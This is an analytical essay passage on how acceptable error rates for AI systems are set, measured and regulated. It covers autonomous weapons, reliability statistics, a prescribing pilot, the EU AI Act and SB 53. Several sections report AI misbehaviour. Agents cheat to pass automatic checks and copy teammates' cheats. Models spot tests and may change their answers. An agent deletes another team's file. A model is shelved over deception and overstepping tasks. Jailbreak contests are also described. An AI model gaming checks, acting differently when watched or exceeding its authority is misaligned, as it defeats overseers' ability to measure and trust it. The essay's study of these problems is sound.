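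The main reply is that refusing to use autonomous weapons can lead to more deaths. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states must use them once they comply with the laws of war at least as well as the average human-controlled system. Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, expects them to reduce suffering overall. Suppose human-controlled drones wrongly kill a civilian in 1 per cent of 10,000 strikes, and autonomous drones would do so in 0.5 per cent. A ban would then result in 50 more civilian deaths. But if autonomous drones are cheap and spare the attacker's soldiers, an army may use them more often. At 30,000 strikes they would kill 150 civilians, compared with 100 under human control, despite their lower error rate.

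*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* describes the two sides as deadlocked. It places the burden of proof on supporters of a ban for every objection except those about compliance with the laws of war, and finds that they have not yet met it. Diplomats have concentrated on human control. In March 2026, states meeting in Geneva discussed a draft that calls for "context appropriate human judgment and control" (ThePrint). According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 that week. The chair warned that without agreement some countries might seek a treaty elsewhere (Al-Monitor, 2026).

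In criminal sentencing, refusing to let software decide is unlikely to cause deaths, and a judge can explain a sentence to the defendant and answer for it. But refusing can wrong people. If software gave unjust sentences in 5 per cent of cases and judges did so in 10 per cent, a ban would add 50 unjust sentences for every 1,000 defendants. Supporters of an absolute ban would have to justify it to those 50 people, and general repugnance is a poor justification. A better rule would let the software advise and a judge decide, provided the judge really examines the case.

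### When no person made the error

The philosopher Robert Sparrow bases his case against autonomous weapons on responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its designers built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict, its commander never ordered the attack, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that armies must not use weapons likely to cause deaths for which nobody is responsible.

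Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that people who give a dangerous task to an agent unfit for it are responsible for the result. Commanders who arm children are responsible for the killings those children commit, and an adult who lets a learner drive alone is responsible for the crash.

Simpson and Müller find a different gap, which applies to any tolerated error rate. When a failure falls within the tolerated rate, there may be nobody to blame. Engineers build a bridge to withstand particular loads and weather, and if it collapses under a load it should have carried, somebody is responsible. But if a flood that comes once in 300 years destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, if regulators accept that a malaria drug makes 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate, one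 hallucination doesn't show that anyone did wrong. Simpson and Müller still hold the company that sells the drug responsible, because it knowingly sells a product that can do serious harm.

If a regulator allows a prescribing system to cause ten deaths a year and it causes ten, perhaps nobody is to blame for any of them. If it causes 15, the operator is to blame for five, but there may be no way to tell which five. In a similar example from Hansson, a chemical raises the number of leukaemia cases among 1,000 people from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which patients it made ill. A family that had to prove the operator was to blame for their relative's death would usually get nothing, so the operator should compensate all 15 families.

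Blame is only one kind of responsibility. Douglas and colleagues distinguish it from the duties to explain what happened, compensate the victims and prevent the next error. The law can assign these duties in advance, even when nobody is to blame. A project page at the Blavatnik School of Government similarly argues that regulating weapons can create responsibility where none existed. A licence for a prescribing system could require its operator to explain every death, pay the family and correct the fault.

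However, regulators can't pass on all the responsibility. Simpson and Müller hold that if an engineer follows a safety standard and has no way of knowing it is too lax, the public that set the standard is responsible for the deaths.

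## Whether a very low error rate can be demonstrated

A limit is of little use unless somebody can check whether a system meets it. Suppose a regulator allows a prescribing system one fatal mistake in 10 million prescriptions, and the operator tests it on 10,000. A system that meets the limit will almost certainly make no fatal mistakes in the test, but a system 100 times worse would also have a 90 per cent chance of making none.

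### The rule of three

A short formula gives the error rate that an error-free test can support. If a system errs with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the error rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

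p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 error-free trials, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that a system's error rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because a worse system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

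This is the shortest test that could work. A single error raises the 3 to 4.7, which makes the test more than 50 per cent longer. Even a system with half the permitted error rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the shortest test without an error, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, a system must have an error rate about 58 times lower than the limit.

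### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate per mile) without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would be killed, and would take the same fleet 400 years.

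Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock called such figures a theoretical minimum, because real cars will injure some people during the tests. They concluded that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries.

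"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. Waymo's cars have driven almost exactly that far, 271.3 million miles, but Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths. A regulator could infer from Waymo's much lower rate of injury crashes that its death rate is also lower than human drivers', but this assumes that a Waymo crash that injures someone is no more likely to kill than a human driver's.

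### One in a billion

By the rule of three, aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate. One computer would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 computers running at once would need 34 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, a tester would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is far too few to establish a rate.

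They also asked whether engineers could find and correct faults, then extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first correction to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause most failures show up early, and the rest can stay hidden for a very long time. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

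Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who knows nothing else about a program should believe after watching it run for t hours without a failure. Their answer was

chance of lasting s more hours = t / (t + s)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about 1 chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. The observer needs other evidence, such as the developer's record, to be more confident, and such evidence rarely adds enough. If the developer has made ten products by the same method and all were reliable enough, a similar formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough. The remaining 1 in 12 chance that it isn't would be far too high for an aircraft's flight controls.

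Combining two systems doesn't remove the need for long tests. If each fails less than once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together less than once in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments can't establish independence at that level. Showing that the two fail together less than once in 100 million uses takes 300 million joint trials, as many as for a single system with the same limit.

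The aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours is still a reasonable aim. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of having the failure at some point in 30 years. They objected that aviation's software standard required a very low failure probability but accepted weaker evidence because nobody could prove that software met the requirement.

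Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can prove, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. What a tester can prove depends on the system and the budget. If the evidence falls short, they thought the two honest choices were to keep the system out of use or to openly accept a higher risk during its early years.

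### Decisions that testers can repeat quickly

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, a tester could expect to wait 1.3 years for the first failure instead of more than a million years. They thought this was little help with aircraft, whose controls process ten or more inputs a second.

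Many AI decisions do fit the exception, because a prescribing system handles one case at a time and its operator can run thousands of copies. If each case takes a second, 1,000 copies could work through 22 million test cases in about six hours. The slow part is deciding whether the answers are right. The table uses the error rates calculated earlier for the imaginary system that writes a million prescriptions a day, and assumes that a pharmacist needs one minute per case:

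| Mistake | Highest error rate | Error-free cases needed | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing an allergy | 1 in 3,650 | 10,950 | 183 hours |
| Missing a dangerous drug combination | 1 in 7,300 | 21,900 | 365 hours |
| Overlooking kidney disease | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Prescribing ten times the right dose | 1 in 7.3 million | 21.9 million | 365,000 hours |

One pharmacist could check the first three in about a year. The last would take about 200 years, although a simple program could do most of the checking by comparing each dose with the normal range.

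As Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011, cheap computing lets testers simulate very long use, so confidence in the result depends mainly on whether the test set-up and the way answers are checked can be trusted. If the pharmacist overlooks half of the system's mistakes, a test with no recorded errors supports only a limit twice as high as the error rate in the table. If every allergy in the test records has a ticked box, the test can't show that the system misses allergies recorded only in a doctor's notes.

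### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

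If each patient gets one prescription and the physician finds no errors, the results from the first 100 patients support an error rate below 3 per cent, and the results from all 500 support one below 0.6 per cent. A system that makes an average of one error per 200 prescriptions has a 61 per cent chance of making none in the first 100 and an 8 per cent chance of making none in all 500. If the true rate were 0.6 per cent, about 60 of the next 10,000 patients would receive a wrong prescription.

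That may be good enough here, because the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and few mistakes would do serious harm. The same stages would be much too short for a dangerous drug. If 1 mistake in 50 killed the patient, an error rate of 0.6 per cent would give each prescription a 1 in 8,300 risk of death, which is higher than the yearly maximum that HSE allows for the public. The length of each stage should depend on how much harm an error can do.

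The weekly samples can also be combined. If the physician checked 50 prescriptions a week for a year and found no errors, those 2,600 cases would support the claim that the error rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent, provided the company had not changed the software during that year.

### Levy and Perl's certificate

In the first stage of the scheme that Levy and Perl propose, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure probability and the variations that the system must cope with, such as glare or scratches on a car's camera lens. In the second stage, a tester who needs no access to the inside of the model takes these steps:

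1. Collect pictures that the network classifies correctly, and make many small random changes to each one.
2. Record how confident the network is in the likeliest wrong answer after each change.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, or can be converted to one. Then use the curve to calculate how often the wrong answer would win.
4. Average the results over all the pictures and add a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one.

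The model passes if the average plus the margin is within the authority's limit.

Their example is an emergency braking system with a limit of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence. Levy and Perl note that a developer can calculate the necessary number of samples in advance, but they don't give it. For a margin of one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(1 / 0.01) / (2 × (10^−9)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10^18

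Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples, each a separate picture, that a computer testing a billion pictures a second would need 73 years. A test with no failures needs only ln(1 / 0.01) / 10^−9, or about 4.6 billion samples, which would take the same computer less than five seconds. The inequality requires so many more because it has to hold for any failure rate, including rates near 50 per cent, where sample averages vary far more than they do near zero. No model could pass at this limit, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon safe models.

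The limit in the example is also per hour of driving, while the test measures failures per picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If a single misread picture could cause a crash, the network could misread only about one in 36 trillion pictures and still meet the limit. A real braking system would probably compare several pictures before acting, but then the tester would have to test sequences of pictures.

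The bell curve in the third step lets a tester estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the curve fits. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. If the true curve had slightly thicker tails, such as those of a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom, the probability at that distance would be about 1 in 38,000. A check on 100 samples would usually miss the difference. Levy and Perl report that in one trial on text with typing errors, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the truth. That is accurate enough for a failure rate of 5 per cent, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

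When inputs contain typing errors, language models' scores often don't fit a bell curve. Levy and Perl suggest that the tester then choose a related set of variations that does fit, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate then won't cover typing errors, which users will still make.

The certificate also doesn't cover fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs unlike those in the agreed range. A welfare agency's software could pass even if most of its false accusations were against one group. The first stage of the scheme is more useful than the second, because a developer can't pick a limit that its model already meets if an authority publishes the limit and the range of inputs before anyone runs a test.

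### When a test stops predicting errors

A test predicts later errors only if the later cases resemble the test cases. Suppose a new drug comes out after the test, 1 patient in 1,000 takes it, and the prescribing system makes a dangerous mistake with 1 in 10 of those patients. The error rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if the system made no errors in a billion test cases.

Updates cause a similar problem, because only the old version has the error-free record. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make a program. If a company replaced its cars' software every 20 million miles and nobody died, each version's record would support only the claim that its death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Earlier versions' records still provide some evidence if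 the change was small and confined to one part of the program, but retraining a neural network can alter its answers to almost anything.

A busy service can rebuild its evidence quickly after an update. The system that writes a million prescriptions a day would need only three days without a mistake to support an error rate of 1 in a million. But some mistakes take weeks to discover, and patients bear the risk while the new evidence is collected.

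Attackers also make a measured error rate unreliable, because they look for inputs that make a system fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes contests in which people try to break models' safeguards. In a November 2026 contest, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded against the most resistant of 24 models and 11.4 per cent against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 95 per cent chance of breaking the most resistant model's safeguards at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

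AI agents that work together also learn from each other, so their errors are not independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see when they would cheat to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. An operator who tested one agent thousands of times would learn little about how often a team of them cheats. Catching the first cheat wouldn't solve the problem, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

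### Models that suspect a test

Some models now recognise that they are probably being tested, and may then give the answers their evaluators expect. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment test. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

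A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently, but even a modest change in behaviour can ruin the test. For example, a model might make a dangerous choice once in 100 cases, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96 per cent of 3,000 test runs, only about 120 runs can reveal the problem, and there is a 30 per cent chance that none of them does. The tester would then apply the rule of three to 3,000 clean runs and claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate in ordinary use is close to 1 in 100. If the model never suspected a test, it would have almost no chance of completing all 3,000 runs without a dangerous choice.

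More runs of the same kind would not remove this bias, but more realistic tests might. Developers can also look for mistakes in ordinary use, as OpenAI does when it monitors how its models behave inside the company. The problem is much smaller for a network that only reads X-rays, because it cannot detect whether an X-ray is part of a test.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some researchers try to predict rare failures from the near misses in a small test. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that gets 100 safe answers may still get a dangerous one later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability of a bad answer to each test question, then applies extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

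In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in a million chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If that trend continues, the riskiest of a million questions has a 1 in 100 chance. This forecast doesn't require asking a million questions, but it fails if the trend changes after the first thousand.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of n future questions will be riskier than some threshold:

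1 − (share of questions below the threshold)^n

If 1 question in 10,000 is above the threshold, 10,000 new questions have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The researchers tested their method on 309 questions in 25 wordings each, and used 30 per cent of the 7,725 prompts to forecast the risk from the rest. The forecasts worked, but both sets of prompts came from the same 309 questions, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the method works on kinds of question that nobody thought to include.

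Developers can also search for inputs that cause failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* warns that such a search may find failures too rare to matter and miss others that will occur. It suggests building tests from past use or a small trial, and updating the forecast after release. These forecasts can help an operator decide how fast to expand a service, but they can't prove an error rate of one in a billion, because no test is large enough to check whether the trend holds at that level.

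### Rates that testers have measured

Testers report failure rates for today's AI agents that are far above any industrial limit. Gray Swan measured how often agents built on 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

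| Figure | Rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats | 62.8 in 100 | Run of a test scenario |
| GPT-6.2 Astra cheats | 1 in 125 | Run of a test scenario |
| Lowest claim HSE would accept for safety software in 1992 | 1 in 10,000 | Occasion when the plant needs the software |
| Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 80 times HSE's figure, but that ratio doesn't measure how much safer the model needs to be. Gray Swan averaged the rates over 25 scenarios of its own choosing, and nobody knows how often agents meet similar situations at work. If 1 real task in 1,000 presented the same temptation, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 1 task in 125,000 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 1 in 1,600. Most cheating also does much less harm than a reactor that fails to shut down. The test measures only the agent's behaviour, and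 an operator may have other safeguards that stop cheating from doing damage.

A small test can also miss large differences between scenarios. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Five runs without cheating support only the conclusion that the cheating rate for that variant is below 45 per cent.

Measured rates depend on instructions too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent with the ordinary instructions to 8.5 per cent with the strictest, although four models cheated more when the instructions forbade it. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so a tester who relied on the automatic score would have put their failure rate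 at 58.5 per cent instead of 73.9. To get a figure that a regulator could compare with HSE's, an operator would have to test the whole service on its own cases, with its usual instructions and safeguards, and have someone check how the agents reached their answers.

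## Who sets the limit for AI

Even after an operator measures an AI system's error rate, someone has to decide what rate is acceptable. Two of the most important AI laws, in the European Union and California, leave most of that decision to the companies they regulate.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, puts heavy duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who is eligible for public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended in July 2026, sets out the main duty. A developer must identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the duty covers wrongful refusals as well as deaths. The developer must then reduce those risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable".

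The article sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer runs the risk assessment, so it decides first, and an authority can only challenge that decision afterwards. Before selling the system, the developer must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The developer therefore can't choose a threshold after seeing the results, but it still makes the choice, whereas Levy and Perl want a public authority to do so. One company could allow its welfare software 1 wrongful refusal in 100 claims and another 1 in 10,000, and both could call the remaining risk acceptable.

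Article 15 calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must state in the instructions for use (the European Commission's *Article 15*). Buyers can then compare products, but a single accuracy figure can mislead them. If 1 claimant in 100 commits fraud, software that never accuses anybody is 99 per cent accurate, while software that catches every fraud but falsely accuses 1 honest claimant in 50 is only about 98 per cent accurate.

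It is also unclear how much a developer must spend on safety. Article 9 requires developers to design out risks as far as is "technically feasible", while ALARP takes cost into account. With a disproportion factor of 2, ALARP would let the prescribing system's operator refuse training that costs five times the value of the lives it saves. Read literally, Article 9 would require the training because it is feasible.

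Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called the draft law's approach to acceptable risk unworkable. They supported amendments that would have taken reasonableness, costs and benefits into account and required more guidance from regulators. The relevant article in the final Act covers only risks that a developer can "reasonably" reduce, but it doesn't mention costs. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable residual risk" as risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). If courts agreed, that would settle the question of cost, but it would not set a numerical limit.

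None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply to welfare software and other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates from 2 August 2028.

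The delay is partly due to late technical standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets these standards, so any numbers that developers have to meet in practice will probably come from the standards. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments only bought the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but people who want a firm limit can make the same complaint about the amendments, since the delay hasn't produced one.

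The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from these models' developers and fine them, as Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute explains in an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Under a code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should estimate large-scale risks by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are.

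### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to regulate "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law defines a catastrophic risk mainly by the size of the harm (AGORA's copy of *California SB 53*, 2025). It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

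The definition contains no probability. In 2001, HSE chose almost the same size of accident, 50 or more deaths, but also limited its frequency to 1 in 5,000 a year. If a dozen developers each stayed at that limit, such an accident would happen about every 417 years, compared with about every eight years if each accepted a yearly risk of 1 in 100 as too small to be material.

The law also doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set their own thresholds. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

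The definition covers only incidents that involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Most of the errors that matter for driving, prescribing and welfare fall outside it. If a faulty update to a prescribing system killed 10,000 patients, the incident would probably not count, because a mistaken prescription isn't murder.

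### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit a developer could set. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards once a model has it.

Regulators can use a risk limit to set a capability threshold. In a hypothetical example, a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. If five groups attempt such an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. Experts then estimate which abilities would help a group that much, and those abilities become the capability threshold. If the number of groups later rises to 50, the same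 model, just at the threshold, would add 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit.

Koessler and colleagues give five arguments for risk thresholds:

- They concern the harm to society, whereas a capability may turn out to be harmless.
- They can use one unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and biological weapons alike, so developers can spend money where it prevents the most harm.
- They tie risk estimates to decisions, which makes the estimates harder to ignore.
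- They settle what is acceptable in advance, so a company can't talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds.
- They leave developers free to invent better or cheaper safeguards.

They also give four arguments against thresholds. Estimates of the risks from frontier AI are very unreliable, because there have been few incidents to learn from and because companies and governments each hold only part of the information. A general-purpose model has countless uses, so somebody must decide which consequences count. Developers have an incentive to produce low estimates. Setting a threshold also requires contested judgements, such as how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the probabilities are unknown.

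A developer makes these judgements each time it releases a model, even if it refuses to set a threshold. A more practical problem is that risk estimates may be too low. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate the probability of each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. This makes the result harder to steer, but small biases multiply. If five assessors each halve their estimates, the combined probability falls by a factor of 32.

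Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. That is sensible for biological attacks, which are too rare for their rate to be estimated by counting. It is less relevant to welfare software or a prescribing system, whose operator can check thousands of decisions and count the mistakes. A regulator could limit wrongful refusals now, even if no one can yet forecast catastrophes reliably.

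When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, three companies had published policies based on capability thresholds. Twelve companies have now published safety frameworks, and both the EU's code and SB 53 rely on such documents. Methods for estimating the risks have developed more slowly. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, explain that risk assessment in nuclear power and aerospace depends on listing the ways a system can fail, which nobody can do for a model with so many uses. They compare two proposed replacements, neither of which is ready for large-scale use. In one, analysts trace particular scenarios, such as a cyberattack, and estimate how likely and harmful each is. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts can update when new evidence arrives.

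Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models. They separate problems that need more science from those where experts already agree but companies haven't acted. In the established process they describe, an organisation decides during planning how much risk is acceptable, before it identifies or estimates any particular risk. Developers can set that limit without better forecasts. Choosing 1 in 10,000, for example, is a decision about values, even if nobody can yet show that a model meets it.

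### What developers have committed to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject and 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. The overall scores gave more weight to the criteria the researchers considered more important. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54.

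These totals are only a rough guide to safety, partly because they measure what companies write rather than what they do. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. The researchers, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, measured companies against an ideal that some of their group had helped to develop, and SaferAI had also helped to write the framework that came third. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the assessment.

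The findings on risk tolerance depend less on the researchers' judgement, because a framework either contains a probability or doesn't. None of the 12 stated how much risk the developer would accept in terms of both probability and severity. Some of them did define the harm they wanted to avoid:

| Source | Size of harm | Highest yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, 2001 | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 |
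| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | None given |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion of damage | None given |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | None given |

OpenAI's definition starts at a much larger disaster than xAI's, but that doesn't make its standard more lenient, because strictness also depends on the probability a company accepts. A company that accepts a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of thousands of deaths may be more cautious than one that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths. Without the probabilities in the last column, nobody outside the companies can tell which standard is stricter.

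Almost every developer also scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got 10 per cent for drawing on research and on information shared through industry forums. HSE, by contrast, consulted the public in 2007 about the societal risk from chemical sites.

Some frameworks also measure risk against what competitors do. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, the company could lower its safeguards if another company released an equally dangerous model without them, because its own model would then add little risk. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause. This reasoning is correct for a single company but can fail for the industry. Suppose two companies each have a model that would double the chance of an attack, and releasing the second model would not raise it further. If each company expects the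 other to release, each can say that its own release makes no difference, and the chance of an attack doubles without either company exceeding its limit. Koessler and colleagues had warned about this in 2024. A regulator could prevent it by setting one baseline for all companies.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks. So a developer can hold back a valuable product under its own standard, even though no law specifies how much deception is too much.

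Only part of that standard is public. The OpenAI framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed defines severe harm and sets the levels of capability that trigger safeguards. For models that might not follow their developers' intentions, it lists aims, such as the model being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Stelling and colleagues gave these aims 50 per cent, the best score in the industry, but described them as unmeasurable goals for behaviour. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI does set a measurable threshold, which applies if AI speeds up the company's progress to five times its 2024 pace for several months.

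Without a published limit on deception, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard narrowly or badly, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the same standard. Gray Swan measured the newer model's cheating rate, but the framework gives no maximum to compare it with. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have been hard to prove that the company had broken its own rules.

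SB 53 makes this worse in one respect, because it gives developers a reason to avoid numerical commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. That is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the companies concerned, but a developer that promises a deception rate below 1 in 1,000 is still easier to fine than one that promises to take deception seriously. A law that fines developers for breaking their commitments should also require those commitments to include numerical limits.

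### Who should choose

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide how many wrongful refusals a faster benefits service is worth, because expert knowledge can't settle that question and voters can remove the people who answer it. Legislatures can set numerical limits, as Congress did for errors in food aid, but correcting a badly designed limit takes another law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the last of the Act's high-risk rules will apply in 2028. An error limit written into a law that takes this long could be badly out of date by the time it applies.

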